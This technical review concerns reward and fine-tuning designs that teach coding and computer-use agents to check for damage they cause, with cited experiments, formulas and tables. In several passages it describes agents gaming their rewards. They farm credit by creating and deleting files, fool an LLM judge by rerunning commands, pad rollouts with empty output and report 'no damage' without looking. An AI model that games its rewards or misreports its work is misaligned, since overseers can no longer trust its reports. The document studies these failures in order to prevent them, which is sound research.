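The rule engine can penalise the next action instead. After a deletion, it can record that a check is due, clear the record when the agent lists the folder, and apply the penalty if the agent makes another change or finishes while the check is still due. The penalty then falls on a specific action that a program can recognise. Li and Shi already do something similar on a set of file-handling tasks, where they penalise the agent for submitting a change it hasn't tested. Applying this to every risky change is an inference from their design.

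Another experiment tested this approach on real software bugs, with an 8-billion-parameter agent that was too weak to fix any of them. The agent received credit for running tests or making a genuine edit, and a penalty for editing without testing or repeating a failed command. In two training runs, the agent ran tests more often, reaching 7.6 and 12.9 times per episode, and untested edits fell towards zero. With the outcome reward alone, its behaviour didn't change, since every rollout failed.

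This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make an agent check after a change, but weak evidence that the checks do any good. Li and Shi acknowledge that rewarding tests automatically produces part of the rise, and they give more weight to the fall in the penalised behaviour. But running a test after an edit both earns the credit and avoids the penalty, so the two results aren't really independent. No bug was fixed with either reward, so the extra tests can't have turned a failed solution into a working one.

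Rewarding each check also encourages the agent to create more things to check. If every deletion followed by a listing earns $+\beta$, the agent can keep collecting credit by repeatedly creating and deleting temporary files. In the bug-fixing experiment, which also rewarded edits, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 and 11.4 without any gain in success. Capping the total credit per rollout would limit this behavior.

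The developer also has to decide which changes require a check. Requiring one only after changes that are hard to reverse, such as deletions and sent messages, would avoid pointless test runs in the middle of a series of edits.

A coding agent needs such rules for shell commands, which are hard to sort into types. In the file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced all their hand-written rules with three general ones, and the agent learned almost as efficiently. The general rules used only the environment's error codes and labels that mark each tool as observing, changing, verifying or finishing. This works if each tool does only one of these things, but a shell can do all four, so the developer's program would have to parse the command or compare snapshots to find out what the command did.

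### When good habits hurt the task

Li and Shi also warn about giving credit for following rules of general good practice, such as reading before writing. Once the agent has mastered the task, it may keep collecting this credit even when doing so hurts its performance on the task. On the file-handling tasks, agents drifted towards long episodes in which they followed the rules excessively, unless the researchers phased the credit out.

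The effect was much worse on an airline customer-service benchmark, where success depends on what the customer is entitled to. With generic rules, such as confirming before making a change, the agent stopped making risky changes within a few rounds of training. More specific rules, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, removed the harm, because a correct modification depends on the information in the reservation. But agents trained with the specific rules did no better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone.

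Li and Shi conclude that a process reward helps if following the rule it rewards is also a way to succeed. Whether post-action checks meet this condition depends on the environment. If the grader does not test for damage, as most of the graders described earlier do not, a credit for checking is the kind of generic rule that fails, because checking does not raise the agent's score. Agents that check succeed more often when hazards are common, the damage can be repaired and the grader tests for it. The credit and the outcome reward then favour the same behaviour. The developer therefore probably needs the hazards, a grader that tests for damage and the process reward together, though no experiment here compares the combination with its parts.

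### Checks that could not have found the damage

Suppose the agent in the renaming example deletes the notes and then reruns the tests. The rule engine rewards the agent for following a change with a check, although no test reads the notes. Rerunning the tests is an uninformative check here, meaning one that satisfies a reward rule but could not have revealed the damage.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) encountered a crude form of the problem in *Lean4AgenticRL*. Their agent writes a plan for its task, and a language model translates the plan into stages with formal goals. Afterwards, programs and a language-model judge decide whether each stage met its goals. If a goal requires repeated attempts to fix and retest something, the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times.

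The reward combines three signals. The outcome $\alpha$ is 1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one. The stage reward $\beta$ is 1 if a stage met its goals and −1 if it didn't. The third signal, $\gamma$, is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules against empty activity and 0 for every other step. Each step first receives

$$r^{(0)} = \alpha + (0.2 + 0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}[\alpha = 1])\,\beta,$$

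and if $\gamma = -1$, the smaller of $r^{(0)}$ and −1 replaces this value.

| Reward for a step | Stage met its goals | Stage didn't | Step breaks a $\gamma$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed rollout | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Except for penalised steps, every step of a successful rollout earns more reward than any step of a failed one, so the agent can't make up for failure by scoring well with the judge. $\gamma$ is never positive, so it can't increase the agent's reward either.

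These process rewards apply only to groups in which no rollouts succeed or at least 75% do. In all other groups, each step receives $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues restrict the rewards because successes and failures in a mixed group already give a useful comparison, and the agent gets another chance to fool the judge each time it is used.

Five of the six $\gamma$ rules penalise:

- the third consecutive run of the same command;
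- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- commands and scripts that only print fixed text (two rules);
- steps before the last one that call no tool.

The sixth penalises repeating a command within the same stage if the environment hasn't changed since the last run. It allows the agent to run `git status` again after a deletion, as it should. But it also penalises waiting for a slow server and then repeating the same query, which Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built into their wrapper for cases where the first look is inconclusive. A developer whose agent works with slow servers would need to add an exception.

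Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without $\gamma$. The model solved 56.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with $\gamma$ and 49.4% without it, a gap of about two standard errors. The difference in behaviour is clearer. Without $\gamma$, the trained model repeated commands 67% more often than the untrained model and made 19% more tool calls than the model trained with $\gamma$. It learned to fill its rollouts with printed text and repeated read-only commands. Training with $\gamma$ almost eliminated this behaviour.

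A second ablation, on the untrained model, removed the plan and lowered the score from 44.0% to 42.4%. Neither ablation tests the restriction to certain pass rates. All the scores measure task success, so it remains unknown whether the agents noticed more of their own damage.

The six rules also detect only repetition and empty commands. A single test run after `git clean` breaks none of them, yet it can't reveal the loss. To catch such cases, a developer could run the agent's check in two copies of the project, one with the notes and one without. The tests and `git diff` would give the same output in both copies, so they would earn no credit. `git status` and a directory listing would earn credit because their output would differ by one line. The program could also make this comparison after a run in which the agent did no damage, by deleting the notes from one copy, so the agent would have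 no reason to delete them itself. None of the work discussed here tries this, and the method would still give credit to an agent that has no earlier listing to compare with.

### Rewarding what a check leads to

A developer can also reward the result of a check, regardless of its form. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competitive programming problems. The model alternates between writing a solution and writing tests for it. An interpreter runs the tests and returns the results, and the model tries again. Training rewards the final solution and adds two rewards for individual turns.

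The first reward goes to the turn in which the model writes tests, and equals the share of those tests that a known correct solution passes. This discourages wrong tests but not uninformative ones, since an easy test copied from the problem statement also gets full marks. The second reward is the improvement in the solution's pass rate $r_k$ from one attempt to the next. It goes to both the attempt and the tests written just before it, so a test that exposes a bug and leads to a repair receives more than one that exposes nothing.

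Rewarding improvement looks like an invitation to start with bad code. But the first attempt receives its own pass rate, and each later attempt receives only the change, so over three attempts the rewards add up to

$$r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) = r_3.$$

A bad first attempt lowers the reward by exactly as much as the later repair raises it. Jin and colleagues also don't apply the reward for tests to the turns that write code, so the model can't increase that reward by writing trivial code that is easy to test.

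The table shows the share of problems solved after up to eight attempts, for four versions of the reward.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Final solution only | 36.1% | 27.4% |
| With reward for valid tests | 36.8% | 27.8% |
| With reward for improvement | 38.0% | 28.2% |
| With both | 37.7% | 30.4% |

Rewarding valid tests alone added less than a point on either benchmark, and rewarding improvement added somewhat more. These differences are small, but eight repeated evaluations in a similar comparison with another model varied by only about 0.3 points. With the outcome reward alone, revision made some correct solutions worse (1.3% on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests). With the full reward, the model had better tests and fewer false alarms to act on, and revision made no correct solutions worse.

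All of this concerns final checks on a standalone program, where the tests change nothing outside the program and training relies on a known correct solution. The same arithmetic would still solve the problem with the bonus for catching damage. If the developer deducts 0.3 when the agent does the damage and adds 0.3 when it catches the damage, a repaired run stays at 0.8. If the developer also assigns each amount to the action that earned it, as Li and Shi do, training can discourage the deletion and encourage the check in the same rollout. In the group with three clean runs and one repaired run, the deletion would have an advantage of −0.45 and the check +0.15, before any rescaling. None of these experiments tests that combination on damage the agent caused itself.

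### Rewarding a correct verdict

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether another agent had completed a computer task. The judge receives the other agent's actions and last few screenshots. It can give a verdict at once or use a second model, the probe, to look for specific evidence in the live environment, such as a setting that no screenshot shows. A program supplies the correct verdict.

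The reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and whether the judge used the probe. Without probing, a correct verdict earns more and a wrong verdict is penalized more. Failing to reach a verdict earns the least. In an illustrative example, a correct verdict earns 1 without probing and 0.8 with it, and a wrong verdict earns −1 without probing and −0.8 with it. A judge that is 90% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.8 if it answers now and 0.72 if it probes and becomes 95% sure, so it should answer. A judge that is 60% sure has an expected reward of 0.2 if it answers now and 0.56 if probing makes it 85% sure, so it should probe. If a judge is more likely right than wrong, a probe that can't change its confidence always lowers its expected reward, so this scheme discourages uninformative checks without needing a definition of them.

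On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the judge's agreement with the correct answer rose from 73.7% to 79.4% after it learned from another model's examples, and to 82.0% after reinforcement learning. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, Wang and colleagues found that 62% of the probe's actions went towards relevant evidence under the trained judge, compared with 48% under GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16% to 6%. Training with this reward, after the initial examples, can improve what a model chooses to look at, which is where earlier attempts to increase checking with reminders had mostly failed.

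The judge examines another agent's finished work, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an agent that has just deleted something itself. But a developer could adapt the reward by having the acting agent report, after a risky change, whether it did any damage, and checking the report against the snapshots. If a correct "no damage" is rewarded as much as a correct "damage", the agent gains little by breaking things. It could still do obvious damage to be more certain of its answer, so this reward should be small compared with the penalty for damage. Hazards also have to be common in the training environment, because if only 5% of risky changes do damage, an agent that always answers "no damage" without looking is right 95% of the time.

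## Teaching checks by demonstration

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a check only if the agent already makes it occasionally, because it learns from rollouts the model itself produced. If the agent rarely checks, a developer can first show it how through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text. These demonstrations seem to work best when they start from the agent's own mistakes.

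### When the agent almost never checks

Suppose an agent makes one risky edit per rollout and checks it 1% of the time. A group of eight rollouts then contains at least one check with probability $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%. The other 92% of groups contain no checks for a reward to reinforce.

A reward for repairing damage depends on a longer chain of events. If the edit does damage 40% of the time, a check reveals the damage 60% of the time, and half the repairs succeed, only 0.12% of rollouts contain a successful repair prompted by a check.

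| Share of risky edits that the agent checks | Groups of eight with at least one check | Groups of eight with at least one repair after a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 57% | 9% |
| 30% | 94% | 25% |

The problem is slightly less severe for ordinary file edits. Zhang and colleagues found that models checked 6% to 14% of their editing turns, and most rollouts contain several such turns. The problem is probably worse for less familiar checks, such as comparing directory listings from before and after a deletion. In Li and Shi's access-file task, reward alone failed completely, and training worked only after they added a demonstration.

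In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size on Countdown, a number puzzle, using identical reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to verify its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours, the same reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they contained the behaviours, but filler text of the same length did not help.

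When the examples demonstrated four behaviours together, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. A demonstrated check may also fade if the reward doesn't depend on what the check finds.

Reinforcement learning does not always strengthen checking, even when the model already does it at the start. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model more accurate, but the model used the word "recheck" no more often than before. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers and then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge rose only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it on judging solutions raised its accuracy to 62.3%.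 These studies concern written reasoning, where checking only requires writing more text and there is no environment to damage.

### Handing over to a teacher

Luo and colleagues use demonstrations to improve the final checks of terminal agents. Their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, has five steps:

1. The student, which is the model they want to improve, works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution, right or wrong.
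2. A stronger teacher model takes over with the same transcript and the same environment. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
3. The official grader scores the final state, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. They remove the temporary instruction from the transcript, so that the student learns to check without it.
5. They fine-tune the student on the teacher's part of the run. The student's part stays in the transcript as context.

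The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=t_c}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta\bigl(a_t^{\text{teacher}} \mid x, \tau_{<t}\bigr)\right],$$

where $x$ is the task, $\tau_{<t}$ the transcript before step $t$, $t_c$ the point at which the candidate is complete and $T$ the end of the run. The sum starts at $t_c$, so the student sees its own mistakes but doesn't learn to repeat them.

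Under the temporary instruction, the teacher must choose checks whose expected results don't come from the code under test. It should use a copy for any check that might alter the finished work, which would have prevented the trouble with the Git server. If a check fails, the teacher must first decide whether the work or the check is at fault. It should stop once it has enough evidence, so a correct candidate can still provide a useful example of when to finish.

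GLM-5.2 was the teacher for three Qwen3.5 models, each trained on about 7,500 tasks. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained each model on full demonstrations of the same tasks, in which the teacher did all the work from the beginning. The table shows the average share of tasks solved over three evaluation runs.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Full demonstrations | Teacher takes over at the candidate |
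|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The takeover method raised scores by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks resemble those used in training. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks and harness were different, full demonstrations lowered scores by 6 to 26 points, while the takeover method changed them by −2.2 to +4.3 points.

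Not all of the improvement comes from checking. Averaged over the three models, the first candidate was right 5.5 points more often after training, and the gain between the first candidate and the end of the run grew by 7.2 points. That later gain depends on both finding faults and fixing them, so it doesn't show which of the two improved. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify may also influence earlier decisions, which would explain the better first candidates. Another possible explanation is that the teacher's repairs also teach the model how to solve the task. Better first candidates account for more than half of the method's 7-point lead over full demonstrations on Terminal-Bench, so that lead is only partly evidence of better checking.

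On tasks that all three versions of a model could solve, training with the takeover method reduced the number of turns by 12% to 36% and tool calls by 1.5% to 17%, but the models generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens. The total number of tokens still fell by 0.3% to 22%, because the model rereads the whole transcript at every turn and there were fewer turns. That total counts tokens read and written equally. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the 27B model saves nothing and the other two cost more to run than before.

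### Why the mistakes should be the student's own

A model that learns by copying another meets situations that the demonstrations never covered. Suppose the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the teacher also reached. One departure can take it somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, set out the resulting bounds for a task of $H$ steps:

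| Where the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ | Bound on additional expected errors | With $H = 30$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| In situations that the teacher reaches | $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$ | 4.35 |
| In situations that the student reaches | $\varepsilon H$ | 0.30 |

These are worst cases, and the lower bound assumes that training achieves the same small error rate in the situations the student itself reaches, which are often harder.

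The mismatch matters for checking because what an agent should look for depends on what has gone wrong. GLM-5.2's first candidates on Terminal-Bench were right 45% of the time, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-9B. A student trained only on the teacher's runs therefore gets many examples of checks that pass, and may get few examples of the errors it typically makes.

Luo and colleagues tested this by training a student model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four sets of demonstrations for the same tasks. The teacher, GLM-5.2, always did the checking and repair, but the candidate came from a different model in each set. The student solved 33.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks after training on its own candidates, 31.5% and 31.8% with candidates from the two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. The differences among the Qwen models are well within the variation between runs. The 4-point gap between the student's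 own candidates and the teacher's is more convincing, but it is based on only three runs of each.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it varies the source of the earlier steps separately from the source of the current action. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra guidance for the task. When the student had produced the earlier steps, 83% to 85% of the training examples contained an error that was still uncorrected, compared with 14% to 19% when the teacher had produced them.

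Gao and colleagues then restarted trained versions of Qwen3-14B from the same 100 flawed transcripts on each of three benchmarks. The version trained on the student's earlier steps and the teacher's next action corrected the most errors and finished the most tasks. They also found that the teacher should take over between actions. When it took over after the student had written its reasoning and half of the next operation, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56% for Qwen3-8B.

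Copying full demonstrations can even make an agent less likely to finish its task. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to copy an expert on WebShop, a simulated online store. The expert succeeded in 53% of attempts. The students succeeded in 24% to 43% before training but only 15% to 19% afterwards, when they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. An agent could plausibly learn to check its work endlessly in the same way. But on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, copying the expert improved all three students.

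### Reinforcement learning after the demonstrations

Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation uses only supervised fine-tuning. Several other projects follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but none of them trains an agent to look for damage outside its task.

Lyu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter student attempt mathematics and research questions with a code interpreter and a search engine. A teacher corrected the earliest error in each failed attempt, and the student continued from there. After an initial round of copying, the student averaged 41.7 on eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the corrected attempts raised the average to 46.1, and reinforcement learning raised it to 52.3. In one example, the student was asked about an actor's best-known role. Before reinforcement learning, it answered with the first plausible result; afterwards, it ran another search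 to confirm the answer. But each reinforcement learning rollout began just before the original error, and the student received a bonus for avoiding it, so the method mainly teaches the student not to make the mistake.

The choice of demonstrations affects how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues had an expert explain each of a student model's wrong actions and give a better one, then fine-tuned the student on both. They ran GRPO on τ²-Bench from three starting points: a 4-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on full expert demonstrations, and one fine-tuned on the explanations and corrections. The model fine-tuned on full demonstrations earned more reward in training than the one with no fine-tuning but did no better on new tasks. The model fine-tuned on explanations and corrections scored about 5 points higher than both.

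τ²-Bench compares the final database with a reference, so an unwanted change can cost the agent its reward. That makes this result more relevant to self-caused damage than a score on Terminal-Bench. However, the expert's correction replaces the wrong action and doesn't show how to undo its effects, and the experiment covers only one model.

Two projects on software bugs measured the quality of the checks themselves. One of them, described in *ExecCritic* (2026), trained an agent to write tests for reported bugs. The agent succeeded 39.6% of the time after learning from demonstrations and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Adding more demonstrations had begun to help less, but the agent still needed them at the start to learn how to explore a project, build a test and submit it.

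In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model rejected 73.0% of incorrect repairs after fine-tuning and 87.4% after reinforcement learning, and it also accepted more of the correct ones. Both versions judged the same repairs, so a change in the kind of mistakes can't explain the improvement. Before training, the median test contained no assertions, so it could not reject anything. After training, it contained 11. Rewarding correctness alone produced only about a third of the gain in rejecting incorrect repairs, which supports rewarding the check separately.

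Reinforcement learning may also increase how much an agent checks. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the average number of different checking commands that coding agents ran after their last edit rose from 2.03 early in training to 2.53 late in training. When the same model attempted the same task several times, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks had a pass rate 4.2 points higher than the others. However, the agent may be more likely to write checks when an attempt is already going well.

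### Demonstrating checks for damage

Luo and colleagues' method would need two changes to teach an agent to find something like the lost notes. The temporary instruction tells the teacher to confirm that protected files and unrelated state are unchanged, but the method selects runs using only the official grader. So the student would learn as much from a teacher that only repeats the tests as from one that reports the missing notes. A developer could instead compare the final state with a snapshot and keep only runs in which the teacher repaired or reported the loss.

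The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for training agents that operate a device through its screen. A teacher scores the student's individual steps, and after an error it takes over and demonstrates the recovery. The developers then apply both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For deletions, the teacher would sometimes have to take over before the risky command, so that the demonstration includes the listing that comes before it. The developer could apply the loss only to this listing and the later comparison, so that the student doesn't learn to run the command. *S²R* (2025) uses a similar restriction for written reasoning. It trains on every verification step but, of the solutions, only on the last, correct one.

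The teacher may need help finding the damage. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the reference actions and grading criteria from their expert, students trained on its explanations scored 7.5 points lower on average. A developer could likewise give the teacher the list of changes from the snapshot comparison. But a teacher that has this list might report the missing file without looking for it, and the student would then learn to report damage without evidence. To prevent this, the developer should keep a run only if an observation in the transcript reveals the loss before the teacher mentions it.

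## How step limits, token costs and speed rewards discourage checks

An agent that has learned from demonstrations to check its environment may stop doing so in later reinforcement learning if checking lowers its reward. A check raises the agent's expected reward only if its expected benefit exceeds the reward lost by making it, $c$. Developers raise $c$ when they limit the length of rollouts, penalise tool calls or tokens, or reward speed. Training software that runs many rollouts at once can also favour short ones, even if the reward doesn't depend on time.

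| Pressure | How it discourages a check | Checks most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns, tokens or time | The agent may reach the limit before it finishes | Any check in a long task |
| Price on tool calls | Each call beyond an allowance lowers the reward | A check after every change |
| Price on tokens | Long reasoning, commands or output lower the reward | Checks with long output, such as `git diff` |
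| Reward for speed | Slow rollouts earn less | Test reruns |
| Asynchronous training | Slow rollouts may contribute fewer updates | Test reruns |

### Caps on turns and context

Under a turn limit, a check doesn't reduce the reward if the agent finishes with turns to spare. But if rollouts that run out of turns score 0, one extra check loses the whole reward in every rollout that would otherwise have succeeded on the last permitted turn. If this applies to 2% of rollouts, then $c = 0.02$, which is more than the 0.015 that a check was worth in the earlier example where 5% of actions did damage.

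On hard tasks, agents can reach their turn limit in most runs. In the hardest setting of *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent built on a DeepSeek model reached the 24-turn limit in 7 of 10 runs even with its full transcript available. When the harness compressed the transcript, the agent spent turns looking up information it had already seen. At tenfold compression, its average task completion fell from 83% to 66%.

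Compressing the transcript is a particular problem for checks that compare two states. To notice the lost notes, the agent needs a directory listing from before the clean-up. If the harness has dropped that listing from the transcript, the agent can't get it again, because the folder has changed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that learns to write its own summaries when the transcript gets long. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so training discourages summaries that lose important information. But unless the reward depended on the notes, training wouldn't teach the model to keep the listing.

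Agents may also choose their checks badly when they can make only a few. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited notes from earlier work. The notes had six entries, one of them critical, and agents could check between one and four. With one check allowed, they chose the critical entry in 5.3% of episodes, compared with 17% for a random choice. With four, they chose it in 88.7%, compared with 67% for a random choice. Agents that received the correction followed it about 95% of the time, so their main difficulty was choosing which entry to check. The experiment used one set of notes and no training, but it suggests that a tight limit can lead agents to choose their checks less well, in addition to reducing how many they make.

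### Rollouts that hit the limit

How much a step limit discourages checking depends on how the developer treats unfinished rollouts. Suppose a group has four rollouts. Two finish successfully, one fails, and in the fourth the agent solves the task but hits the limit while still checking its work.

| Treatment of the unfinished rollout | Its reward | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 0 | −0.50 |
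| Earns partial credit | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Left out of the update | – | – |

*FrogNano* (2026) describes training a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, which gets partial credit of 0.5 if it solves the task but reaches a limit on context, turns or time. If the other three rollouts in the group failed, the unfinished rollout would have an advantage of +0.375, so training would make its checks more likely.

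Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), written with the Agentica team, takes the last approach in the table. The training software ignores every rollout that reaches the maximum context or number of steps, or takes longer than 20 minutes to generate. The developers had noticed that an agent may stumble on a correct repair within ten steps, fail to realise it, and keep changing random files until it hits the limit. If the tests still pass, rewarding that rollout would reinforce the random changes. They argue that rewarding only deliberate submissions encourages the agent to test rigorously so that it is confident before it submits.

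That argument is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, leaving out unfinished rollouts prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a run that used this method, the agent took more steps as training went on and wrote less at each one. Together AI doesn't say how many of the extra steps were tests, but it reports anecdotally that the agent always seemed to look for the project's existing tests and run them to check that its repair hadn't broken anything. The reward already favoured this, since it required that tests which passed before the repair still passed afterwards.

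Excluding unfinished rollouts from the update also removes a reason for the model to finish in time. Cursor cites an earlier study in which excluding them made outputs grow too quickly, and it saw no benefit in its own small-scale trials. It therefore keeps them in the update, although the model's summaries make them less common.

### A price on tool calls

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four small models on 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. Part of their reward measures how many calls from a reference solution the agent has made. An agent can raise that score by making many calls in the hope that some will match, so the researchers added a penalty:

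$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil.$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls the agent makes, $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the reference solution, and $B$ is the budget. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5, so the agent can make about 50% more calls than the reference solution without a penalty.

Suppose the reference consists of four writes, so the budget is six calls. An agent that reads the result after each write makes eight calls and loses $\alpha \cdot 2/6 = \alpha/3$, or about 0.17. An agent that makes all four writes and then reads once makes five calls and loses nothing. The penalty therefore favours one final check over a check after each write, even when one of the writes is a deletion.

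The efficiency term has a weight of only 0.15, so the loss of 0.17 lowers the total reward by just 0.025. Checks can reduce the reward more through another term, weighted at 0.2, which measures the share of calls that use a tool named in the reference solution. If the reference contains no reads, every check lowers that share, even those within the budget.

| What the agent does | Calls | Loss from efficiency term | Loss from tool-name term | Total loss |
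|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four writes, no reads | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four writes, one final read | 5 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Four writes, two reads | 6 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Four writes, a read after each | 8 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The maximum total reward is 1.3, so the loss in the last row is almost a tenth of the maximum. The agent also gets no direct reward for discovering damage, because the reward function scores its calls and doesn't compare the final state with the permitted changes.

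The penalty made the models better at using tools. To see how much the penalty contributed, the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward changed.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without extra calls ($\beta = 0$) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No tool-name term | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |

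According to the paper's table, removing the penalty lowers the total score across the three benchmarks by a little under six points, while keeping the penalty but setting the budget equal to the reference lowers it by about nine. The paper's text instead attributes the nine-point loss to removing the penalty with its adaptive budget. On two of the three benchmarks, the penalty with the stricter budget did worse than no penalty, so the allowance for extra calls seems to matter at least as much as the penalty.

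These differences may partly be chance. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different teacher model, the same student model scored 6.4 points lower on BFCL Multi-Turn, in a comparison they describe as within noise. The experiment also didn't count checks, so it can't show whether the penalty reduced them.

### A price on tokens

Whether a token penalty discourages checks depends on which tokens it counts. *FrogNano* counts only those the model writes. A finished, successful rollout earns 1 if it uses at most $N$ tokens, and $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$ if it uses a larger number $n$. If $N$ is 10,000 and the agent has already used that many, four `git status` calls of 50 tokens each would reduce the reward by about $0.02\alpha$. Reasoning at length about what each result means would reduce it much more, although the agent may need that reasoning to notice a missing file.

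Cursor's length penalty for Composer 2 counts almost everything: thinking, tool calls, tool output, the final message, and the number of calls and turns. A weighted sum of these gives the effort $x$, and the penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}.$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ set the curve's slope, $(1+kx)^{-q}$, so each further unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before. With the illustrative values $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the penalty rises by 0.5 per unit of effort at $x = 3$ but only 0.1 at $x = 99$. Cursor chose this shape to make the model quick on easy tasks while letting it think longer on hard ones.

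A check would therefore be penalized five times as heavily in the short task as in the long one. That makes sense if users mind a delay more on a simple request, but the damage an action can do depends little on the length of the task. The renaming job takes only a few calls, yet `git clean` deletes the notes just as it would at the end of a long task.

A penalty on steps can also favour checks that a penalty on tokens would discourage. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), for example, a separate model chose among five proposed actions at every step of a coding task. This shortened the average run from 46.4 steps to 35.9 but raised its total cost to 2.32 times the original. This verification comes before each action, but in Luo and colleagues' experiment, training on checks of finished solutions also led to fewer turns and many more written tokens.

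### Rewards for finishing sooner

MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes how the company trained its M2.5 model. The training reward includes the relative time taken to complete a task, counting delays from tools and sub-agents as well as the time the model spends generating tokens. MiniMax says this is meant to make agents run parts of a task in parallel.

A speed reward discourages slow checks more than quick ones. A directory listing takes a fraction of a second, plus the time the model needs to call it and read the result, while a large project's test suite can take minutes. Running calls in parallel saves little time, because a post-action check has to wait for the action to finish. An agent that starts a deletion and a directory listing together may see the folder as it was before the deletion.

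However, agents trained with speed rewards can still learn to test their work. Cursor's *Composer* introduces an earlier model in the same series, which the company trained to use tools efficiently and in parallel. The model also learned to fix linter errors and to write and run unit tests, without being rewarded specifically for doing so. Such tests help an agent complete its task, so they can be worth the time they take. Cursor doesn't report how often the model ran them, or how often it would have done so without the speed incentive. The company has kept rewarding efficiency in later models. Composer 2 learned to make several tool calls in parallel under its length penalty, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the training of Composer 2.5 also rewarded brevity.

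### Faster rollouts, more updates

Training can favour speed even when the reward doesn't. To avoid waiting for the slowest rollout, developers often let many workers run tasks at the same time and update the model as results arrive. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, argue that this gives fast actions more updates. If the agent chooses action $x$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(x \mid s)$, and the action takes time $\Delta t_x$, they estimate the number of samples collected in a period $T$ as

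$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}.$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to finish after two minutes or to rerun the tests and finish after six. By this formula, training would include three times as many examples of the agent finishing without rerunning the tests.

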